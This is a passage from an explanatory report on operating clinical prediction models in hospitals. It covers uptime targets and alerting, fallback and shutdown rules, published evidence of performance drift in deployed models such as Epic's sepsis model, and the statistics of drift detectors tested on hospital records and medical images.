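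Next, the team needs a service level objective, such as delivering 99% of scores on time. The remaining 1% is the error budget, the share of late or missing scores the team will tolerate before it has to act. At Control Tower's 80,000 calls a day, a 99% target allows 800 late or missing scores a day, or 24,000 in a 30-day month. A 99.9% target allows 80 a day.

The budget lets the team respond differently to fast and slow problems. The team could phone someone immediately when one hour uses 5% of the monthly budget, and open a routine repair request when three days use 20%, which happens when about 2% of scores are late. If calls to the model came evenly, an hour-long outage would affect about 3,300 scores, or 14% of the monthly budget. If they came in six equal batches a day, one failed batch would use more than half the monthly budget.

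A target set across all patients can hide a serious failure for one of them. WardRisk makes 1,920 scores a day for 80 patients, so a 99% target permits 19 late ones. All 19 could belong to the same patient, perhaps because of an error in that patient's record. A second limit, such as no patient going more than two hours without a current score, would prevent this.

The target also needs a starting point. Measuring the time from when a result enters the EHR to when a score first uses it is better than measuring computation time, because WardRisk would meet any reasonable computation target in the timeline above. It is also better than measuring the age of each value, because yesterday's lactate may be the newest result. With a target of 90 minutes, the lactate in the example would be late, since it took almost four hours.

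### Building an operations alert

An alert on slow scores doesn't catch a fast model that is using old data, so the team also needs a check that data have arrived. This check compares the age of the newest entry in each feed with what is normal for the time of day, since laboratories file fewer results at night. It has to treat each feed separately because a steady flow of vital signs would otherwise hide a stopped laboratory feed.

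Duke built two monitors for this reason, one for the connections to the EHR and one for the daily and weekly counts and averages of the model's inputs and outputs. Sepsis Watch was up 99.34% of the time in its six-month pilot, which implies about 29 hours of downtime. In one of the four recorded interruptions, data was not updating.

A check on call volume should have an upper limit as well as a lower one, because Mayo's error log includes a day when extra traffic made predictions time out. For a scheduled model, the most useful measure is the number of patients scored in each run divided by the number on the ward.

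The UCLA system sends a score to the EHR only when it has changed. This saves traffic, but in the EHR a patient with a stable score looks the same as a patient whose scoring has stopped. UCLA has automatic checks for failures. A design like this could easily also send a timestamp with every run, even when the score hasn't changed.

Many teams have the program send a message when it fails, as CHARTwatch does. Faust and colleagues recommend building such messages into scheduled jobs. But a program can't send one if the server is off or the schedule never started it. A second computer should therefore check for a message after every scheduled run and raise the operations alert if none arrives.

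Checks can also raise too many false alarms. A check that runs every five minutes runs 288 times a day, so if 1% of the results are false alarms, the team gets about three a day. Requiring two failures in a row cuts this to roughly one a month, if the false alarms are independent, and delays detection by only five minutes. The practitioners surveyed by Naveed and colleagues also found thresholds hard to set.

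Finally, the alert needs a recipient and a deadline. For WardRisk, the person on call might have 15 minutes to acknowledge it before it goes to a colleague. If the fault isn't repaired within 30 minutes, the charge nurse should hear that the scores are out of date. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, recommend deciding in advance on escalation thresholds and on what the system does when it fails or declines to answer.

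### How late is too late

The acceptable delay depends on the decision. US hospitals report how often they complete one set of sepsis treatment steps within three hours and another within six. The three-hour steps include taking blood cultures, measuring lactate and giving antibiotics. Before Sepsis Watch, Duke's emergency department completed all three in time for 51% of its sepsis patients.

Those patients met the criteria for sepsis a median of 1.9 hours after arrival, and a quarter met them within 50 minutes. If Duke had used Control Tower's four-hourly schedule, roughly four in ten would have met the criteria before their first score. With hourly scoring, about one in seven would have. Both figures are rough estimates from the published quartiles and assume that patients arrive at random times and that scoring is instant. COMPOSER predicts sepsis within the next four hours, so a four-hour-old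 COMPOSER score covers a period that has already ended.

For palliative care, the slowest step is the daily email. The operator works only on weekdays, so a patient whose risk rises on a Friday evening waits until Monday, even if the model scores patients every minute. The trial described by Wilson and colleagues aims to shorten the time to a palliative care review, and a weekend operator would shorten this part of the wait.

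People can also add to the delay for sepsis. At first, the Duke nurse who monitored Sepsis Watch phoned a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message to the patient's own nurse. The team changed this so that the monitoring nurse spoke directly with the patient's nurse. It also measured part of the human response time, from when a patient appeared on the first screen until the monitoring nurse moved them to another list.

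Rules that protect staff from repeated clinical alerts also add delay. After CHARTwatch sends a page, it sends no more about that patient for 48 hours. COMPOSER sends no alerts for a patient for eight hours after a nurse selects "no infection suspected". If the nurse is wrong, or the patient develops an infection two hours later, a new score can't trigger an alert until the eight hours are over.

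### Fallback and automatic shutdown

A fallback is whatever staff or software use when the normal system isn't working. For example, CHARTwatch reuses an extract up to three hours old, and its team also prepared emails to tell users when an outage starts and ends. The rules below, for WardRisk, are invented.

| Fault | What the system does | What the nurse sees |
|---|---|---|
| One data extract fails | Uses the last one, if under three hours old | The score, with the time of its data |
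| Laboratory feed stops, vital signs continue | Scores with the inputs it has | The score, marked incomplete |
| A new version gives wrong scores | Returns to the previous version | A notice of the change |
| No feed has updated for three hours | Withdraws all scores | A message to assess patients by hand |

A fallback must not depend on the part that failed. If Sepsis Watch's learned model broke, its fixed rules could still find patients who already meet the sepsis criteria, but the rules use the same data feed as the model and would stop being useful if that feed failed. A nurse can calculate a score at the bedside without the model or the feed, provided that staff still know how.

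Most of the argument over automatic shutdown concerns the second row, where the scores are impaired but not worthless. Suppose four of the 80 patients will deteriorate by tomorrow. WardRisk would page the nurse for three of them if it had all its inputs, and for two if it had no laboratory results. Leaving it on without those results is better than shutting it down only if the benefit of the two pages outweighs the harm from the other two patients' misleadingly low scores.

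A team can estimate the first half of this comparison before launch by deleting the laboratory results from past records and counting the patients who still score above 15%. The second half depends on whether nurses check low-scoring patients less often, which is hard to estimate from past records.

Automatic shutdown is most justified at night and on weekends, when a fault may run for hours before anyone reads a message. It is also well justified when the scores are clearly wrong, such as after a unit error that affects every patient. But a faulty check can shut down a working system, and the people who rely on it may not notice that the pages have stopped. Automatic shutdown should therefore require stronger evidence than an operations alert does, such as two independent checks failing together, and it should always notify the ward.

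COMPOSER has a narrower safeguard. When a patient's data are unlike its training data, it marks the case as indeterminate and gives no prediction, but it still scores other patients. A hospital could treat stale data the same way and withhold scores only for patients whose key inputs are missing or too old.

### Whether faster scores help patients

The reports on these systems don't compare patients whose scores arrived early with similar patients whose scores arrived late, so they provide little evidence about how much a faster model would help.

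Boussina and colleagues reported that 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital after COMPOSER went live, against the 11.4% expected from earlier trends. The study compared having the clinical alert with not having it and was not randomized. The fall in mortality was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

In the same study, the time from arrival to antibiotics for a typical 80-year-old man was 7.7 hours if the nurse chose to notify a doctor immediately and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. That gap of almost seven hours is far longer than any wait for an hourly run. But nurses presumably notify doctors sooner about patients who look ill, and those patients would get antibiotics earlier anyway.

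At UCLA, mortality among high-risk patients didn't change significantly while anaesthetists had the list or afterwards. Only 9.4% of the requested survey responses came back, and these reported some action in 35 of 260 cases, so the result is weak evidence about the speed of the scores.

Yousef and colleagues point out that silent trials can measure how fast a model runs on live cases, but not its effect on decisions or patients. They also describe a study in which pathologists reviewed slides in 58 seconds with AI assistance and 129 seconds without it, but caution that this doesn't show that finished reports would come out sooner.

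A hospital that runs its model hourly could make a fairer comparison from its own records. A result filed at 13:59 enters the 14:00 run, while one filed at 14:01 waits until 15:00. If staff don't time their entries around the hour, chance decides which patients wait longer, much as in a randomized trial. A difference of less than an hour would probably be too small to have a detectable effect on deaths, but it might have one on the time to antibiotics.

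## How deployed models have performed over time

A model can deliver every score on time and still become less accurate. Researchers check for this by comparing its scores with recorded outcomes over months or years. A single poor result at one hospital doesn't show decline, because the model may have done just as badly there on its first day. This can happen when the live data differ from the development data, or when the hospital's patients differ from those the developers studied.

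### What the live feed costs

In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues separately measured the effects of time and the data feed on a model's performance. The model predicts which inpatients at the University of Michigan's hospital will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. They trained it on 175,934 admissions from 2013 to 2017, then ran it daily from July 2020 to June 2021 without showing clinicians the scores, so it couldn't affect treatment.

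After the year ended, the team extracted the same patients' records from the research data warehouse that had supplied the training data and scored them again. Since the patients are the same, any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the data feed. The effect of time is the difference between the warehouse results for that year and for the year before.

| Patients and data source | Admissions | Infections | AUROC | Brier score |
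|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, warehouse | 25,341 | 157 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, warehouse | 26,864 | 188 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 26,864 | 188 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

AUROC fell by 0.011 between the first row and the last. It would have risen by 0.005 with warehouse data, so using the feed instead lowered it by 0.016. These differences are small and based on a few hundred infections, and the 95% confidence interval for the total change runs from a gain of 0.033 to a loss of 0.056.

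The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. Nearly all of the worsening in the Brier score came with time. Ötles and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to infrastructure shift in their abstract, but that is true only of AUROC.

The Brier scores are also very poor. Fewer than 1% of the patients had an infection, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.7% would score about 0.007. The Michigan model ranked patients reasonably well, but its outputs were far too high to read as probabilities, and the scores changed over time mostly because the outputs rose further. That is a problem if a hospital uses a fixed threshold. Among patients above the threshold, the share who had an infection fell from 3.6% in 2019–20 to 2.6% in live use.

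Much of the loss in performance caused by the feed came from patients' medication history. Data took between a day and a week to reach the warehouse, so the live system assembled each patient's last 90 days of medication from the warehouse and from newer tables. When the team substituted the warehouse version of this history, AUROC over the first half of the year rose from 0.769 to 0.787. Outages also affected the scores of a few patients. The live system failed to run on 10 of 356 days, and 41 of the 46 patients whose two scores differed most had been in hospital during many of those days.

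This kind of loss is present from the first day and doesn't grow by itself. WardRisk's team could measure it before launch by running the model silently, later scoring the same patients on data extracted from the warehouse, and comparing the two sets of scores.

### Risk estimates that become too high

The longest follow-ups concern calibration. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) describes work by Davis and colleagues, who used 2003 records from US veterans' hospitals to build models that predict hospital-acquired kidney injury, then tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the same years, so a model that kept predicting the old average would overestimate by about a quarter.

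Guan and colleagues report that Davis's group tested seven kinds of model and that part of the drift came from changes in how the inputs related to the outcome. They also cite a study that found calibration drift in several models predicting death within 30 days.

EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, became even less accurate. In the 2023 paper's data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, the average predicted risk in 2001 was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6% while deaths had fallen to 2.8%, so predicted risk went from 1.4 times the actual death rate to 2.7 times. Surgeons were apparently operating on patients whom the score rated as riskier, with better results.

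If WardRisk predicted 2.7 times the true risk, it would page the nurse at its 15% threshold about patients whose true risk was below 6%. But when a model still ranks patients well, a team can often correct much of the error by rescaling the predicted risks, which is far less work than building a new model.

Two later studies in the review by Guan and colleagues found wider losses in performance. Five machine-learning models of heart surgery risk deteriorated on British data from 2012 to 2019. Four models that predicted hospital deaths from 1.83 million Maryland discharge records remained useful for more than a year, then declined gradually. The Maryland researchers also warned against relying on ten-fold cross-validation, a common test that shuffles the records into ten groups and tests the model on each in turn. Shuffling lets the model train on patients from the same months as the test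 patients, which is impossible for a deployed model.

All of these results come from stored historical records. They isolate the effect of time well because no live feed or clinical alert complicates them, but they don't show how a hospital's own installation would have performed.

### Sudden change in the pandemic

Within a few weeks, COVID-19 changed who came to hospital and which tests they had. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed a model used across the US before and during the pandemic. The model, the Care Assessment Needs score, estimates the chance that a veteran in primary care will die or enter hospital within 90 days. The veterans' health service trained the current version on 2016 data and introduced it in January 2019. Kolla and colleagues recalculated the December scores of about 5.5 million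 people a year and counted the top tenth as high-risk.

| Scores from December | Patients who died or entered hospital | High-risk patients who did | Share of all such patients rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 16% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14% | 48% |

The third column is the positive predictive value, the proportion of flagged patients who have the outcome. It didn't change significantly for the first three years, then dropped. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the fall from 2016 to 2020 meant 18,288 more false positives a year.

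The last column, calculated from the published classification rates, shows that the model found about half of the patients who went on to die or enter hospital each year. It flagged a fixed tenth of all patients, so when the outcome became rarer, more of the flags had to be wrong. Kolla and colleagues also found that 19 inputs had shifted, including outpatient visits, telehealth use and laboratory values, but retraining the model without them did not reduce the drift. That result fits a rarer outcome better than it fits faulty inputs.

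The pandemic may not explain all of it either. The largest single drop was in the scores from December 2019, whose 90-day window closed around the end of March 2020. The outcome rate in that window was a fifth lower than a year earlier. The pandemic alone could have caused that only if admissions and deaths had almost stopped from the middle of March.

Conversation Connect, a model that estimates the risk that an outpatient with cancer will die within 180 days, lost accuracy in a way that more directly affected patients. It uses 159 items from the previous six months of records, and since January 2019 it has prompted doctors at an academic cancer centre to discuss future care with patients whose estimated risk is 10% or more. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, examined 237,336 appointments. The share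 of appointments the model rated high-risk fell from 34.7% before the pandemic to 28.2% in the second half of 2020, although overall mortality was similar. The proportion of deaths the model missed rose from 41.0% to 57.5%.

Parikh and colleagues point to telemedicine and missing blood tests. The share of appointments with no earlier laboratory results rose from 17.7% before the pandemic to 24.1% by late 2020. The average predicted risk was 1.5% for appointments without results and 14.0% for those with them. This resembles the WardRisk lactate problem, except that here the tests had not been done.

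Missing tests can't explain the whole drop, however. If the model never rated a patient without results as high-risk, 42% of appointments with results would have been high-risk before the pandemic. Applying that rate to the smaller share with results in late 2020 gives an overall high-risk rate of 32%, so the extra missing tests would explain at most about 2.7 points of the 6.5-point drop.

The published version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), confirms a large and lasting fall in the number of patients flagged, but reports that calibration and overall discrimination (the ability to rank patients, measured by AUROC) did not markedly decline. AUROC can hold steady while everyone's score drops and more dying patients fall below 10%. Steady calibration is harder to reconcile with the earlier figures, because if scores fell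 and mortality did not, the model should have underestimated risk. The fall in flagged patients is therefore better established than the number of deaths the model missed.

Other pandemic results also depended on the performance measure. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* tested models that predict death after surgery, which occurs in about 1% of patients. AUROC barely changed for at least one type of model, but the trade-off between finding deaths and raising false alarms worsened drastically. Feng and colleagues cite a model for predicting admission from the emergency department that deteriorated because it used breathing rate and how patients arrived, both of which COVID-19 changed.

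### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large supplier of EHR software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6 on a scale of 0 to 100, it flagged 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

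The study found that the model performed badly at Michigan. It is often grouped with evidence of drift, but it covered ten months and reported no trend. Part of the gap between its results and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. The Michigan researchers used public health and Medicare criteria, while Epic relied on signs of treatment, according to a press summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

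The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. A research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is hard to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. A hospital with many such patients could get poor results even if the model had not changed since its release.

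*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted sepsis alerts in four health systems at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the number of inpatients fell by 35% and those who remained were sicker. But the absence of healthier patients would by itself have raised the rate only to about 14%. The total number of daily alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and was still rising two weeks later.

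The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained about how many there were. A 2021 study that counted sepsis alerts did not assess whether the extra alerts were correct. Many of the patients probably were deteriorating, but hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, which calls for antibiotics.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses many small decision trees in place of the original regression formula, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters between 2023 and 2025 at four US health systems that had made this adjustment. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84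 for the first version, which ran silently on the same patients.

When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new version of Epic's model had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or flood its staff with alerts. These results also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

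By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version of its sepsis model, and more than 100 organizations still used the first. In newer evaluations, the results depended heavily on the method. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) found that the second version's performance varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. In the four-system test by Wong and colleagues, the second version's AUROC at Emory was 0.90 when each hospital visit counted once and 0.76 when each prediction counted separately.

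Those differences are larger than most measured drift, so comparing the AUROC of 0.63 from 2019 with the range of 0.65 to 0.84 from 2023 to 2025 can't show whether version 1 improved, declined or stayed the same.

### Models that held up

The UCLA surgical model's AUROC fell from 0.925 in its original test to 0.870 in live use. Wingert and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the smaller set of inputs and the change of patients, so it is weak evidence of drift. Two of the inputs they left out didn't exist until after the operation. The original test also included outpatients, who seldom die and are therefore easy to rank below sicker patients, while the live model scored only inpatients at the larger and busier of UCLA's two hospitals. Leaving out the easy cases lowers AUROC even if the model scores the remaining patients as well as before.

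Wingert and colleagues also suspect that the original figure was slightly too high because it counted some patients' repeat operations. After deployment, the model still ranked patients better than the standard rating that anaesthetists assign before surgery, which had an AUROC of 0.814. The share of patients the model classified as high-risk grew between 2013 and 2025, but mortality also rose slightly, so the increase may have been justified. A single AUROC for the whole period can't show whether the model's ranking got better or worse from year to year.

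*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports a clearer case of stability. The tool helps doctors decide which patients need a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. From October 2021 to September 2022, its AUROC averaged 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from the original tests. Its Brier score stayed at 0.10, and no measure crossed the team's warning limits. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, although the training data contained none, and the hospital was changing its pandemic rules every month. However, one year is a short period, and the Maryland models also held up for that long before they declined.

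Research models tested on later patients provide weaker evidence, because no hospital was using them. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.840 for a lung cancer model on patients diagnosed after its training period. Its calibration held without adjustment. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1.9% died within a year, compared with 81.8% in the highest tenth. The model uses only facts known at diagnosis, which may have protected it from the kind of change in testing habits that affected Conversation Connect.

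*Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) reviewed models that warn of kidney injury 24 to 48 hours ahead. One intensive care model kept an AUROC above 0.80 on later patients and at other sites. Another, which used only 20 inputs, worked moderately well at five Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it locally. The review concludes that using few inputs and adjusting to each site help a model transfer more than a complex design does.

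The veterans' score belongs in this group for its first three years, and arguably for all five if its purpose is to find the people most likely to die or be admitted to hospital. Control Tower's scores were fairly stable for two years, but their accuracy can't be judged without data on outcomes.

### The 91% figure

Articles about monitoring often state that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time. The number comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* by Vela and colleagues (2022), who trained four standard kinds of model on datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. They found degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs.

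The 128 model-dataset pairs were experiments on stored data, and none was a tool that clinicians were using. The four models trained on each dataset face the same changes in the world, so the pairs are closer to 32 independent tests. The researchers also chose the datasets themselves, and a different mix of industries would probably have given a different percentage. Financial data, for instance, can change much faster than the relation between age and death after surgery.

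A count of pairs that got worse also leaves out how much worse they got, so a loss of 0.005 in AUROC and a threefold overestimate of risk would count the same. The study is good evidence that models commonly lose accuracy when nobody updates them, but a hospital can't use it to estimate the chance that its sepsis model will fail or how soon that might happen.

### How fast, and how predictably

The speed of decline ranges from days to a decade. The share of patients with Epic alerts more than doubled in about six weeks, and the mammography software update that Rotalinti and colleagues describe affected an AI system as soon as the clinic installed the update. EuroSCORE's overestimate took ten years to peak. Yearly recalibration would have kept EuroSCORE's predictions close to actual outcomes but would have done almost nothing for a sepsis model in April 2020. This evidence does not support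 a standard expiry date for clinical models.

Slow decline in a model's performance is partly predictable. As care improves, deaths and complications tend to become rarer, so a locked model tends to overestimate them, as the kidney and heart surgery models did. But mortality at UCLA rose slightly, and Conversation Connect's scores became too low, so a team should check outcomes before correcting for the expected trend. Sudden shocks are much harder to foresee, although a team can identify weak points in advance. For example, a model that lowers a patient's score when a test is missing will give lower scores whenever testing falls, whatever the reason.

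The causes of these changes are less certain than the changes. Among these studies, only Ötles and colleagues scored the same patients through two data feeds, so they could directly measure how much the feed contributed. The others observed that accuracy fell while something else was changing. That is fairly convincing evidence of the cause when the change is a pandemic and the timing fits, but much less convincing when accuracy declines gradually while patients, treatments and record-keeping are all changing.

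The published studies also come from a few places. Michigan's patients appear in the infection study, the 2021 sepsis validation, the count of alerts and the test of Epic's second version. Ravi Parikh co-wrote both the cancer study and the study of the veterans' score. Academic centres such as these have the staff to collect outcomes and write papers, and they may also maintain their models better than most hospitals. Ötles and colleagues noted in 2021 that few researchers reported live performance.

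Publication bias could make deployed models look either worse or better than they are. Dramatic failures are easier to publish than a year of stable performance, and the pandemic produced many such failures at once, which probably makes decline look more common and more sudden than it usually is. But hospitals seldom write papers about tools they switched off, and developers have little reason to publish poor results about their own products. To estimate the true rate of decline, hospitals would have to register each model at launch and report the same measures every year, whatever the results.

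## Tests of drift detectors on hospital data

Outcomes can take months to collect, so researchers have built drift detectors that need only a model's inputs and outputs. A detector compares recent data with a reference set, usually from development or the model's first months of use, and raises an alert when the difference passes a limit.

### How the detectors work

The standardized difference is the simplest measure for a single input:

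standardized difference = (recent mean − reference mean) ÷ standard deviation

When WardRisk's hospital recalibrated its thermometers, every temperature reading rose by 0.4 °C. If the readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the standardized difference is 0.8, which is large. But this measure can miss the broken lactate search, which gave every new patient the average value of 1.6. The mean stayed at 1.6, so the standardized difference was zero.

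The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares whole distributions. For every value x, it takes the share of patients at or below x in each data set, F(x), and finds the largest gap:

D = largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

Suppose that 36% of WardRisk's reference patients had a lactate below 1.6, 24% had one above 1.6, and the other 40% were recorded as exactly 1.6 because nobody had tested them. After the fault nobody is below 1.6, so D is 0.36. With 1,000 reference patients and 80 recent ones, chance produces a D above 0.16 at most one time in 20, so the test detects the fault.

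A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better for small changes that persist, because it adds up evidence from one patient to the next. WardRisk's team could use one to watch for a fall in the number of patients scoring above 15%. For each patient, the team needs p, the usual chance of such a score, and k, the change in the odds it wants to detect. After each patient the chart adds one of two amounts to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero:

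- ln(k ÷ (1 − p + kp)) if the patient scores above 15%
- ln(1 ÷ (1 − p + kp)) if the patient does not

With p at 10% and k at 0.5 (a halving of the odds), a patient who scores above 15% lowers the total by 0.64, and any other patient raises it by 0.05. While one patient in ten scores above 15%, the total stays near zero. If the lactate fault cuts that share to one in twenty, the total rises by about 0.017 per patient. With a limit of 3, the alert would come within about 180 patients on average, or just over two weeks on a ward like CHARTwatch's. A lower limit would trigger the alert sooner but cause more false alarms. Feng and colleagues consider this trade-off central to the design of these charts.

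Testing the pixels of a scan one by one would be useless, because the same pixel shows a different part of the body in each patient. Detectors therefore use a representation, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that a neural network computes to summarize the image. One way to compare two sets of representations is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the recent set + average similarity within the reference set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

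One drift test compares how closely recent images resemble reference images with how closely they resemble each other. If nothing has changed, the difference is near zero. The monitored model's outputs can also serve as a short representation of each image, which is useful when a hospital can't inspect a product's internals. Another method trains a second network to tell recent images from reference ones. If it does better than chance on images it wasn't trained on, the two sets differ.

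Finally, a team can train other models for the same task and count how often they disagree with the one in use.

### False alarms and how to set the limits

Mayo's Control Tower has 126 inputs. A team that tested each input daily at P < .05 would get about six false alarms a day (126 × 0.05 = 6.3) even if nothing had changed. If the inputs were independent, the team would have a day with no false alarms about once in 640 days.

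Dividing the cut-off by the number of tests, to about .0004, reduces the days with any false alarm to one in 20, but it also lowers sensitivity. With 80 patients a day and a large reference set, an input would have to shift by about 0.40 standard deviations to cross the stricter cut-off, compared with 0.22 for the original. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, suggest methods that instead limit the share of alarms that are false, which reduces sensitivity less.

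Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because trivial changes become significant. If a team compared 80,000 temperatures from one day (the number of calls Control Tower receives daily) with 80,000 reference values, an average rise of 0.01 °C would give a P value below .0001, although the standardized difference would be only 0.02. Most of those calls must be repeat scores for the same people, because two hospitals don't have 80,000 inpatients. The usual formulas assume independent patients, so they would exaggerate the evidence further. A sensible rule is to require a minimum size of change as well as a small P value.

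For measures such as MMD, no simple formula gives the limit, so teams find it by simulation. Dolin and colleagues describe the permutation test:

1. Compute the difference between the recent and reference sets.
2. Pool the two sets, shuffle them, and split them again into groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the difference between the shuffled groups, and repeat about 1,000 times.
4. Take as the P value the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one.

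Shuffling old and new data together removes any real distinction between them, so it shows how much difference chance can produce. For the result to be valid, a hospital would have to keep each patient's records together when shuffling. Shuffling also can't correct for poorly chosen reference data. If WardRisk's reference data came from the summer, every influenza season would look like drift.

### How many images it takes

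Several of the most careful tests of drift detectors use medical images. Radiology accounted for about 76% of the AI devices the FDA had authorized by December 2025, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested three drift detectors using 130,486 photographs of the retina and a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They changed the mix of patients or the image quality and measured how often each detector detected the change. The best detector was a second network trained to separate old images from new ones. All three kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5%.

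Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They applied MMD to image representations combined with the outputs of a model that looks for 14 findings. In some experiments they filled part of the recent sample with one kind of patient. The last column of the table shows how long a site doing 4,000 scans a year would need to collect the recent images.

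| Study | Change | Recent images | Result | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | Image quality below any in the reference set | 150 | Always detected | 2 weeks |
| Koch and colleagues | Only patients with other illnesses | 1,000 | Always detected | 3 months |
| Koch and colleagues | Patients of one sex only | 30,500 | Detected 79% of the time | 7.6 years |
| Kore and colleagues | Men replace 40% of the sample | 4,000 | P below .05 | 1 year |
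| Kore and colleagues | Men replace up to 50% of the sample | 500 | P never below .1 | 6 to 7 weeks |

An ordinary check for unusual images would miss the changes in patient mix. Koch and colleagues point out that every image from a one-sex clinic would have looked normal in the original data, but the proportions differ.

How easily a detector finds a change has little to do with how much harm the change does. Koch's detectors had by far the most trouble finding a change in the proportions of men and women, and the retinopathy model caught 66% of cases needing referral in both sexes. The share it caught ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. Detectors found shifts towards the smaller ethnic groups with a few hundred to a thousand images, but needed more to find a shift towards Latin American patients, who were already the majority.

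Detectors can also work better for some patients than for others. In the Mississauga data, the combined detector detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but it detected patients over 65 only when they replaced 30%. Kore and colleagues couldn't explain the gap, and they warn that a hospital can't trust such a detector to protect every group equally.

### The seven-hospital Toronto study

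Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tested detection and retraining together in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025). They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model uses 91 inputs to predict each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks.

To choose a detector, the study compared several methods on records altered with artificial noise and swapped inputs. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) applied to the model's outputs performed best. It detected shifts between academic and community hospitals, among patients under 65, and among patients who came from nursing homes or other acute hospitals, but not between the sexes.

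The detector based on outputs caught some changes in laboratory testing but not others. At one hospital, it found shifts when the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed. But it found none when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test in February 2015. The Toronto model may have relied very little on troponin, in which case the detector was right not to flag the change. A detector based on outputs doesn't respond to input changes that leave the scores unaffected, so it spares staff false alarms but isn't a complete check on the data feeds.

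The shifts the team detected generally coincided with worse model performance. After the change in BNP testing, for example, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and by 0.26 for those with nervous system diseases. The team compared many diagnostic groups, some of them small, so the largest drops are probably exaggerated.

The team detected no shift from COVID-19 when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years. Using a 14-day window that moved forward daily, it did detect a shift in April 2020, during the first wave. Pooling several months had diluted a change that lasted only weeks.

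The team then simulated retraining from March 2019 to August 2020. Retraining when the detector found a shift worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. The best settings were a cut-off of P < .01, a sample of 1,000 hospital stays, and training data from the previous 60 days. Training for longer made the model forget older patterns. A ward with 4,000 patients a year would take three months to collect 1,000 stays for WardRisk, so a single hospital could not simply copy these settings.

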